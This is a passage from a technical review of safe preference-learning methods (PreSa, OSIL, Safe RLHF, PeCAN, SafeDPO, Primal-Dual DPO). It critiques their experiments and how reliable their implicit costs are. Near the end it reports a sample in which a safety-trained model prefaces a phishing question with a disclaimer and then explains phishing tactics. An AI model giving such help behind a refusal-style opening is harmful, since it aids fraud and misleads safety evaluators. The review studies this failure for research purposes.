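log( π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = 2a · ( μ_θ(s) − μ_ref(s) ) + ‖μ_ref(s)‖² − ‖μ_θ(s)‖².

In each state, the log-ratio is therefore linear in the action. Suppose a is a steering angle between −1 and 1, the reference policy steers straight ahead on average (μ_ref = 0), and the trained policy steers slightly to the right (μ_θ = 0.1). The log-ratio is then 0.2a − 0.01, which is 0.01 for the trained policy's average action and 0.19 for the hardest right turn (a = 1). Reading the log-ratio as an advantage would imply that a slight right turn is good and the hardest right turn is much better.

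A linear score also cannot represent a state where going straight is safe and swerving either way is dangerous, because its highest value is always at one end of the action range (unless it is the same everywhere). The policy can still behave sensibly in such a state, since its most likely action is the mean. Good behaviour would then hide an error in the implicit reward or cost that more data would not fix.

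### What PreSa achieved

Gong and colleagues compare PreSa with Safe-RLHF (CDT), a version of the explicit method Safe RLHF. This version trains its policy with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), an existing offline method for safe reinforcement learning. Another baseline imitates only the safe trajectories. The table gives average normalised rewards and costs for each group of tasks, and the groups are named after the simulators.

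| Tasks | PreSa reward | PreSa cost | Safe-RLHF (CDT) reward | Safe-RLHF (CDT) cost | Safe imitation reward | Safe imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21) | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletGym (8) | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

PreSa was safer than the explicit method in all three groups but earned less reward. It exceeded the budget on seven of the 38 tasks, compared with 26 for Safe-RLHF (CDT). Its highest normalised costs were 5.89 on HopperVelocity, 4.11 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 3.78 on AntCircle. The paper's main text reports an average cost of 0.78 for PreSa on SafetyGym, but this covers only ten selected tasks. The average over all 21 is above the budget.

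The comparison does not show that using explicit models caused the higher costs. CDT had trouble meeting the budget even when Gong and colleagues gave it the true rewards and costs, with an average normalised cost of 1.06 on SafetyGym and 1.04 on BulletGym. Errors in the learned models probably explain some of the difference between these figures and those in the table.

Safe imitation is a more demanding baseline than it first appears. The paper groups it with methods that have access to the true rewards and costs, but safe imitation uses the costs only to discard unsafe trajectories. It also exceeded the budget on seven tasks, and it earned more reward than PreSa on SafetyGym and BulletGym. However, it needed labels for complete trajectories. When it imitated safe segments instead, its average cost rose to 1.34 on SafetyGym and 2.11 on BulletGym. PreSa's main advantage over imitation may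 therefore be its better use of labels on short segments.

### How much depends on the settings

As expected, raising the threshold δ from 0.55 to 0.95 on BulletGym lowered the average cost, from 2.54 to 0.81. It also lowered the average reward from 0.51 to 0.41. About half of the drop in cost came after δ = 0.85, where the cost was still 1.68. The cost also varied by task. On AntCircle, it was 3.78 even at δ = 0.95, while on BallCircle it was below 1 at every value tested.

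An engineer therefore has to choose δ by trying several values and measuring the policy's cost, not by deciding how much cost to allow. The other settings have to be chosen the same way. Gong and colleagues report that PreSa generally performs well across different values of these settings, but on BulletGym, every alternative they tested for either temperature, or for the balance between safe and unsafe segments, raised the average cost above the budget. For example, changing the temperature β_r from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the average cost from 0.81 to 2.12.

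Other tests suggest that safety labels and reward preferences affect the learned policy differently. On four BulletGym tasks, Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels at random. This raised PreSa's normalised cost from 0.09 to 1.49 on BallRun and from 0.72 to 1.41 on DroneCircle, while the other two tasks stayed within budget. Flipping 30% of the reward preferences left all four tasks within budget, but the reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

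The comparisons seem to help even when the preferred segment is unsafe. When Gong and colleagues removed every such pair, the average BulletGym reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. The smaller dataset may explain part of this change. In BallRun with a budget of 10, for instance, about 80% of the segments were unsafe.

### Human judgements of driving

Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People watched pairs of segments and reported, in separate sessions, which segment completed the task better, whether each segment was safe, and which was better overall. PreSa used the first two kinds of feedback. The researchers compared it with Safe-RLHF (CDT) and a CPL policy trained on the overall preferences. Human evaluators then judged the resulting policies without knowing which method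 had produced each drive.

| Method | Share of drives judged safe | Task completion relative to PreSa |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CPL with overall preferences | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The ranking is consistent with the argument for asking about reward and safety separately, but the sample is small. The paper reports ten trajectories per method across three training runs. Even if this means ten per run on each task, there were only 60 drives per method, and the gap between 0.85 and 0.77 is about five drives, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between PreSa and Safe-RLHF (CDT) is about 13 drives, which is harder to attribute to chance, although three training runs are few for comparing algorithms.

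PreSa also received one comparison and two safety labels for each pair, while CPL received only one comparison. Its advantage could come from having more answers as well as from asking about safety separately. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of answers or the same amount of human time.

### An explicit cost that can be checked

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use data much like PREFINE's but train an explicit cost model. For each of six DSRL tasks, they take 50 non-preferred trajectories, which have both high reward and high cost, and a larger set of high-reward trajectories with varying costs. They remove all reward and cost values from both sets. The cost model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a Bradley-Terry loss trains it to give non-preferred trajectories higher totals than the others. Some trajectories in the larger set are also dangerous,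 so the assumed order holds only on average.

A second loss trains the network to represent nearby steps of the same trajectory in similar ways. The policy then learns to imitate the larger set while keeping its predicted long-term cost low, with a penalty weight that rises when its actions look more dangerous than the recorded ones. OSIL learns to reduce the cost, but its final training loss contains no budget, so an engineer cannot directly set how much cost to allow.

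OSIL had lower costs than the baselines overall. Because its cost model is explicit, Burnwal and colleagues could also test it more directly by plotting each trajectory's predicted total cost against its true total. They report that the model recovered the true cost on Walker2d-Velocity, Ant-Velocity and Point-Circle2, but only partly on Swimmer-Velocity, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1.

Another OSIL experiment replaced the learned cost with the true one to test how much errors in the cost model affect the policy. On Swimmer-Velocity, the two versions performed almost identically despite the imperfect cost model. On Point-Circle2, the true cost gave a better policy even though the learned model had apparently recovered the total cost of each trajectory. One possible reason is that the model distributed those totals incorrectly across steps. A policy's performance is a poor guide to how well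 a method has recovered the cost, so the good results of PREFINE and PreSa do not show how well those methods recovered it.

The scatter plots leave some doubt about what OSIL's cost model learned. In all six tasks, the non-preferred trajectories had a higher average return than the larger set. On Walker2d-Velocity, for example, the averages were about 4,007 and 2,810. Going faster in this task earns more reward but can also break the speed limit, so a model that only measured speed might look like a good cost model. Testing OSIL's model on pairs of trajectories with equal returns but different costs would help show whether it had learned cost or only speed.

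Burnwal and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the choice of non-preferred trajectories. When they used both high-cost and low-reward trajectories on two navigation tasks, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy. A trajectory in that set could be undesirable because it was dangerous or because it did the task badly, and the method could not distinguish the two cases.

### What generated labels can test

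Apart from the two driving tasks, all the feedback in these experiments came from known reward and cost functions. This lets researchers measure a policy's true cost, flip a known share of the labels, and compare a recovered cost with the true one, as Burnwal and colleagues did. With only human labels, it would be hard to tell whether a poor result came from the algorithm or the labelers.

Generated preference labels cannot show whether people choose as the method assumes. Gong and colleagues generated preferences from total reward, although CPL assumes that people judge by regret. They argue that this is acceptable because the reward and the optimal advantage lead to the same optimal policy, but total reward and regret can still predict different choices between short segments. PreSa's results are therefore some evidence that it works despite this mismatch, but they don't show that its log-ratios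 equal advantages.

The generated preferences also lacked Bradley-Terry noise, so they did not directly show how large the reward gaps were. Randomly flipping preferences does not add this information, because it affects easy and difficult comparisons equally.

Safety labels have a similar problem. A formula can always distinguish a segment just below the cost limit from one just above it, but a person watching the two might see no difference. People's ideas of danger may also differ from the benchmark's definition. In a velocity task, the cost depends on a fixed speed limit, while a person might care more about whether the robot looks likely to fall.

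Researchers can also use known costs to choose settings, which would not be possible in the intended use. Verma and colleagues chose β and w on validation data to get the balance of safety and performance they wanted, and PreSa's results on BulletGym depended heavily on its settings. Without a cost function, an engineer would need people to judge drives from each candidate policy, and those judgments would add to the human feedback the method needs.

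## Experiments with language models

Researchers usually treat a language model's complete answer as a single action. This avoids the problems that random transitions and different starting states cause in control tasks. It also leaves only one unknown constant per prompt, which cancels in every comparison.

However, one score per answer does not show which sentence caused the harm. It also leaves out the rest of the conversation, and Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations among the limitations of Safe RLHF. Someone could ask for dangerous instructions in several harmless-looking parts, and scoring each answer separately might miss the danger. Transitions also become random again when a model uses tools, because the model cannot fully predict what a search or a program will return.

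Whether a model meets a budget also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose its average cost is −2 on ordinary requests and 3 on requests for help with a crime. If a third of the requests are for help with a crime, the overall average is −0.33, which meets a budget of 0. If half are, the average is 0.5, which exceeds it.

### Safe RLHF

Much of the later work starts from Safe RLHF, which uses explicit reward and cost models. Huang et al. and Du et al. both reuse its data and trained scoring models.

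Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which makes comparisons between its answers informative. In each of three rounds, they collected three to six answers per prompt, had crowdworkers compare them, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

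Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The final model's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B were as follows:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

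On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 245 means about 80%. Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 judgements almost consistent. People and GPT-4 both judged that the model had improved on both qualities, but people saw a larger gain in helpfulness.

These results are good evidence that training reduced harm, but they do not show whether the model met its budget. The budget limits the average cost, which depends on how harmful each answer is, while every harmful answer counts equally toward the 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also plotted the learned costs of the models' answers. But they generated those answers by always picking the most likely next token, while the budget applies to answers sampled from the policy.

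To test whether adjusting λ during training helped, Safe RLHF also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 also gave worse results than adjusting λ, according to GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal λ leads to the same policy, so either none of the seven weights was close enough to the optimum, or adjusting λ improved the training itself.

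Liu and colleagues report that Constrained DPO earned a significantly higher reward than a safe RLHF method under the same safety constraint. Their algorithm also relies on an explicit cost model to check the budget.

### Implicit and explicit versions of one method

PeCAN takes its scores from log-ratios, while MoCAN, an otherwise similar method, takes them from explicit models, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of implicit scores. Huang and colleagues trained both from Alpaca-7B, using a dataset with about 27,000 pairs of answers for training and 3,000 for testing. MoCAN used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF.

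Huang and colleagues checked whether the safety gain predicted for MoCAN before training matched the gain measured afterwards. Both gains are reductions in average cost relative to Alpaca-7B.

| λ | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
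| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction fell within the interval in six of the eight cases, and in the other two the model was safer than predicted. MoCAN therefore came close to the required margins or exceeded them. But the same cost model set the margins, guided the training and measured the result. The experiment shows that the search for λ and the subsequent training work as intended, but not that people would find the answers safer by the same amount.

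Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of this check because it uses no reward or cost model. They could still have asked people to label its answers, or scored the answers with MoCAN's cost model, since both kinds of score are in log-odds. Without such a test, there is no evidence that PeCAN met its margin.

GPT-4 Turbo scored answers from the MoCAN and PeCAN models against Alpaca-7B's, separately for helpfulness and safety, and PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. The safety scores may not measure safety alone, because the instructions for the safety test begin by asking the judge to evaluate the "helpfulness and quality" of the answers. They then list 14 kinds of harm and add that an answer that avoids them all should try to be more helpful. A model could therefore win on "safety" by giving a more useful answer that was no safer.

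Huang and colleagues used held-out human comparisons to test whether inaccurate log-ratios could explain the difference. They grouped the pairs by the predicted probability that people would prefer one answer, then plotted how often people actually did. If a model is well calibrated, people choose the answers it rates at 80% about 80% of the time. Overall, the explicit models were better calibrated than the log-ratios across safety and helpfulness.

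Poor calibration matters more for a budget than for a ranking. Suppose an implicit cost predicts that 90% of people will find one answer safer, when only 75% do. The predicted log-odds are 2.2 and the true ones are 1.1, so the implicit cost gap is twice the true gap. If every gap at the junction were doubled in this way, PeCAN would stop at a policy whose expected cost was only 0.22 below the reference policy's, instead of the required 0.445. The car's expected cost would be 1.11 instead of 0.888, even though the implicit cost ranked the manoeuvres correctly.

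Some of the difference between MoCAN and PeCAN could come from their training data rather than from PeCAN's use of implicit scores. MoCAN's cost model learned from safety labels as well as pairwise comparisons, while PeCAN's safety policy learned only from the comparisons.

The paper's sample answers also show signs of damaged language. The policy trained only on safety begins one answer with "I how to to suggest", and PeCAN's final model begins another with "I don against advise". A few samples prove little, but an answer that no one would want can evidently still get a high safety score.

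### Reordering pairs by safety

SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) does not use separate reward and cost models. Its data record which of two answers people preferred and whether each answer was safe, as *Suan* (2026) describes in a review of related methods. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It then runs DPO on the reordered pairs.

Suppose that, at the junction, everyone labels fast turns unsafe and medium and slow turns safe, and that the preferences concern reward alone. Before reordering, fast turns win 73.1% of their comparisons with medium turns. Afterwards, they lose every comparison with medium or slow turns. Medium turns still win 73.1% of their comparisons with slow turns.

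With unlimited data and training, the policy approaches probabilities of 0, 0.731 and 0.269 for fast, medium and slow. The log-ratios of medium and slow then differ by 1, which equals their difference in reward, while the log-ratio of fast falls without limit. SafeDPO's implicit score therefore combines a reward with a ban, and does not estimate how dangerous each manoeuvre is. The swap also discards information about how much people preferred the fast turn.

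This policy has an expected cost of 0.731. It would meet a budget of 0.888 but not one of 0.5, and the method has no setting for the budget. A developer may want to ban every unsafe answer, but doing so keeps the average cost within budget only if the answers labelled safe have low enough costs.

SafeDPO also adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which requires a larger implicit reward gap in favor of the safe answer. *BSO* (2026) points out that this margin is a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. In the junction example, the margin would only speed up training, because the gap already grows without limit. Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that *Suan* also describes, was designed to stop the gap from growing this way.

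Unlimited growth is one form of overfitting, and overfitting seems to be a practical problem for safety training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that DPO overfits severely when used for safety, partly because models learn one answer in a pair better than the other. Their method uses mutual information, a measure of how much two quantities depend on each other, to adjust how strongly training pushes on each answer. They report that it made models safer while keeping their general abilities competitive.

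In Du and colleagues' experiments, SafeDPO performed substantially worse than Primal-Dual DPO. This may be partly due to how they ran it. They skipped the additional supervised training that Kim and colleagues use before SafeDPO, so that every method started from Alpaca-7B. They also kept SafeDPO's original learning rate of 0.000001, a thirtieth of the rate they used for their own method. A model that has not had the additional training may need a different rate.

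### Primal-Dual DPO

Du and colleagues tested Primal-Dual DPO on the Safe RLHF data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. They scored the answers with the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models. On TruthfulQA, their method outperformed all the others they tested. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, it beat PeCAN and SafeDPO but not the final Safe RLHF model. However, Primal-Dual DPO needs much less memory than Safe RLHF, and the version with a fixed λ can run on a single GPU.

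The cost and reward models used in this comparison both came from the Safe RLHF project. Their scores may therefore be biased towards the final Safe RLHF model, which was trained against later versions of them. Du and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the final Safe RLHF model again did best. But models that scored higher on harmlessness also tended to score higher on helpfulness, with no sign of the usual trade-off. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rates safer answers as more helpful when the questions are about dangerous topics. If so, the two scores do not measure separate qualities, which makes them poor evidence about a method that is supposed to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

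With a fixed λ, the method closely resembles SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues published in 2024. SACPO first trains a policy for helpfulness and then, as *BSO* explains, realigns it for safety. Primal-Dual DPO's second stage does much the same, at a temperature of β/λ. Du and colleagues use β = 0.1, so λ = 4 gives a temperature of 0.025, the same as in the SACPO model they compare with. They report that their method outperforms SACPO, but at this setting much of the difference could come from details such as the learning rate and batch size.

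Du and colleagues also tested how much the implicit reward contributes. They trained the reward policy on all or a fraction of the roughly 27,000 reward comparisons, then ran the second stage with λ = 3.

| Share of reward comparisons | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | −10.60 |
| 10% | −0.02 | −11.51 |
| 5% | −0.40 | −11.76 |
| 1% | −0.69 | −12.12 |

Using only about 270 comparisons, a 99% reduction in data, lowered the average reward by 0.83 and made the model slightly safer. Both changes would be expected if a less thoroughly trained reward policy stays closer to the reference policy. Because the loss in reward is small for such a large reduction, the final policy at λ = 3 may depend much more on the safety comparisons than on an accurate implicit reward.

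These models used a fixed λ and no budget. The adaptive version has a budget and adjusts λ over 20 training steps using a later Safe RLHF cost model. Du and colleagues tried four budgets and scored the resulting models with the first-round reward and cost models.

| Budget | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −12.34 | −2.47 |
| 1.495 | −9.96 | 3.05 |
| 1.5 | −4.26 | 4.54 |
| 1.6 | 1.66 | 5.63 |

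Looser budgets led to higher costs and rewards, as expected, but the measured cost exceeded the budget in three of the four cases. Training and evaluation used different cost models, so each policy might still have been within budget according to the model used in training. Even so, the budgets are above 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in the Safe RLHF cost models.

The results also seem far too sensitive to the budget. Raising it from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the average reward by 5.7 and the average cost by 1.5, so an engineer who needed to meet a specific budget could not rely on these results. With a budget of 1.495, which Du and colleagues recommend, the model scored worse on both reward and cost than the fixed version with λ = 3. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the adaptive version performs significantly better than the other methods based on DPO.

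The 2026 language-model test of PbCRL adds no evidence about implicit costs, because its cost model was explicit.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers

All these experiments evaluate the answers that a trained policy produces. If its log-ratios are used as a reward, they should also give sensible scores to answers from other sources. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates how well they do this. The paper cites several earlier comparisons, including one by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that found implicit reward models less accurate than explicit ones, especially on answers unlike the training data.

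To make the two kinds of model as similar as possible, Razin and colleagues started both from the same language model and trained them on the same comparisons with the same loss. The models differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit model applied a linear layer to the hidden representation, which is the list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and answer.

They repeated this with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training each configuration three times. The training comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. On each test set, they measured how often each model ranked the preferred answer higher, and treated differences of up to 1% as ties.

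| Test answers | Result |
|---|---|
| New answers from UltraFeedback | Explicit models usually more accurate |
| Paraphrases and translations of UltraFeedback answers | Explicit models usually more accurate |
| Answers about mathematics and code | Implicit models similar or more accurate |

So implicit models are not worse on all unfamiliar data. They have particular trouble when an answer keeps its meaning but changes its words.

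### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues explain this by analyzing how a training step on one answer changes the score of another. An explicit model computes its score from the hidden representation, so raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer. Making one wording more likely may leave a paraphrase's probability unchanged, or lower it, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

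A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose every answer is one word long, and people prefer "No" to "Sure" as a reply to a dangerous request. The explicit model represents "No" as 1, "Nope" as 0.9, "Sure" as −1 and "Okay" as −0.9, and its score is a weight u times this number. Training on the preference might give u = 1, so the scores of "No" and "Sure" differ by 2. The scores of "Nope" and "Okay" then differ by 1.8, so the model predicts that people will prefer "Nope" to "Okay" with probability 0.86, even though neither word appeared in the training data.

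Now suppose the implicit model can adjust only the final layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token. Training on the preference changes only the weights for "No" and "Sure". The probabilities of "Nope" and "Okay" change by the same factor, so their log-ratios stay equal, and the model predicts that each response in the new pair is equally likely to be preferred.

Real training also changes the hidden representations, so an implicit model can generalise better than this. But Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, implicit models can fail in the same way on unseen tokens, while explicit models succeed if their representations are well structured. Their experiments suggest that the weakness persists to some degree in real models.

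They also tested a different explanation, that implicit reward models might be less accurate because they are also policies. Raising the reward of a correct answer makes such a model more likely to produce that answer, which could be a disadvantage if producing correct answers is much harder than recognising them.

In theory, an implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one even if its policy rarely produces a correct answer. With β = 1, the gap in scores can be 1 point while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can therefore still produce correct answers fewer than three times in a billion.

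Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a graph problem whose correct answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. On new graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%, yet the implicit model produced no correct routes. The implicit model's dual role therefore does not explain why implicit models do worse on paraphrases.

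### Can a policy be good if its scores are bad?

One reply to these findings is that people mainly use DPO to train policies, and a policy does not need to score every answer correctly. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer one time in a billion, and that answer's log-ratio is too high by 5. With β = 1, the answer becomes about 148 times as likely, but it still appears only about once in seven million attempts. Such errors could make the log-ratios useless for scoring other models' answers, but they would barely affect the policy's own behaviour unless there were a great many of them.

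This reply works for rare answers but not for common ones. Suppose the reference policy responds to a dangerous request with one harmful text 10% of the time, with a paraphrase of that text 10% of the time, and safely otherwise. Safety training divides the first text's weight by 20 and leaves the other weights unchanged. After rescaling, the policy gives the first text 0.6% of the time and the paraphrase 11% of the time. With β = 1, the paraphrase's implicit cost is −0.1, the same as a safe answer's. The error in the score is also an error in the policy, which still gives a harmful answer more than one time in nine.

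The reply also does not help methods that use log-ratios as scores. If PeCAN's safety policy scores a harmful paraphrase as safe, the final policy can learn the same mistake. Similarly, an error in Primal-Dual DPO's reward policy affects what the second stage learns from the safety comparisons.

### Testing an implicit cost

Razin and colleagues tested general preferences rather than safety preferences. Huang and colleagues' calibration test, which compared log-ratios with human safety judgements, is the closest of these experiments to a test of an implicit cost. It used new pairs from the training dataset, so it does not show what happens when the wording changes. Du and colleagues could have used their two policies to compute an implicit cost for any answer, but they evaluated only the answers that the policies produced.

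A closer equivalent would train an implicit and an explicit cost model on the same safety comparisons, with no extra labels for the explicit one. Both would then score paraphrased and translated answers, which people would also judge. The test would have to measure calibration as well as ranking accuracy, and use safety labels to locate the zero point.

Refusals would make good test cases. Safe answers to dangerous requests often begin with similar words, so a model could do well on familiar data by recognising those words. In one sample published by Huang and colleagues, someone asks how to write a phishing email. MoCAN's answer begins with a statement that this cannot be done legally, then describes how such emails imitate a real company's style and use urgency to pressure the reader. A cost that depended mainly on the opening words would score this answer as safe.
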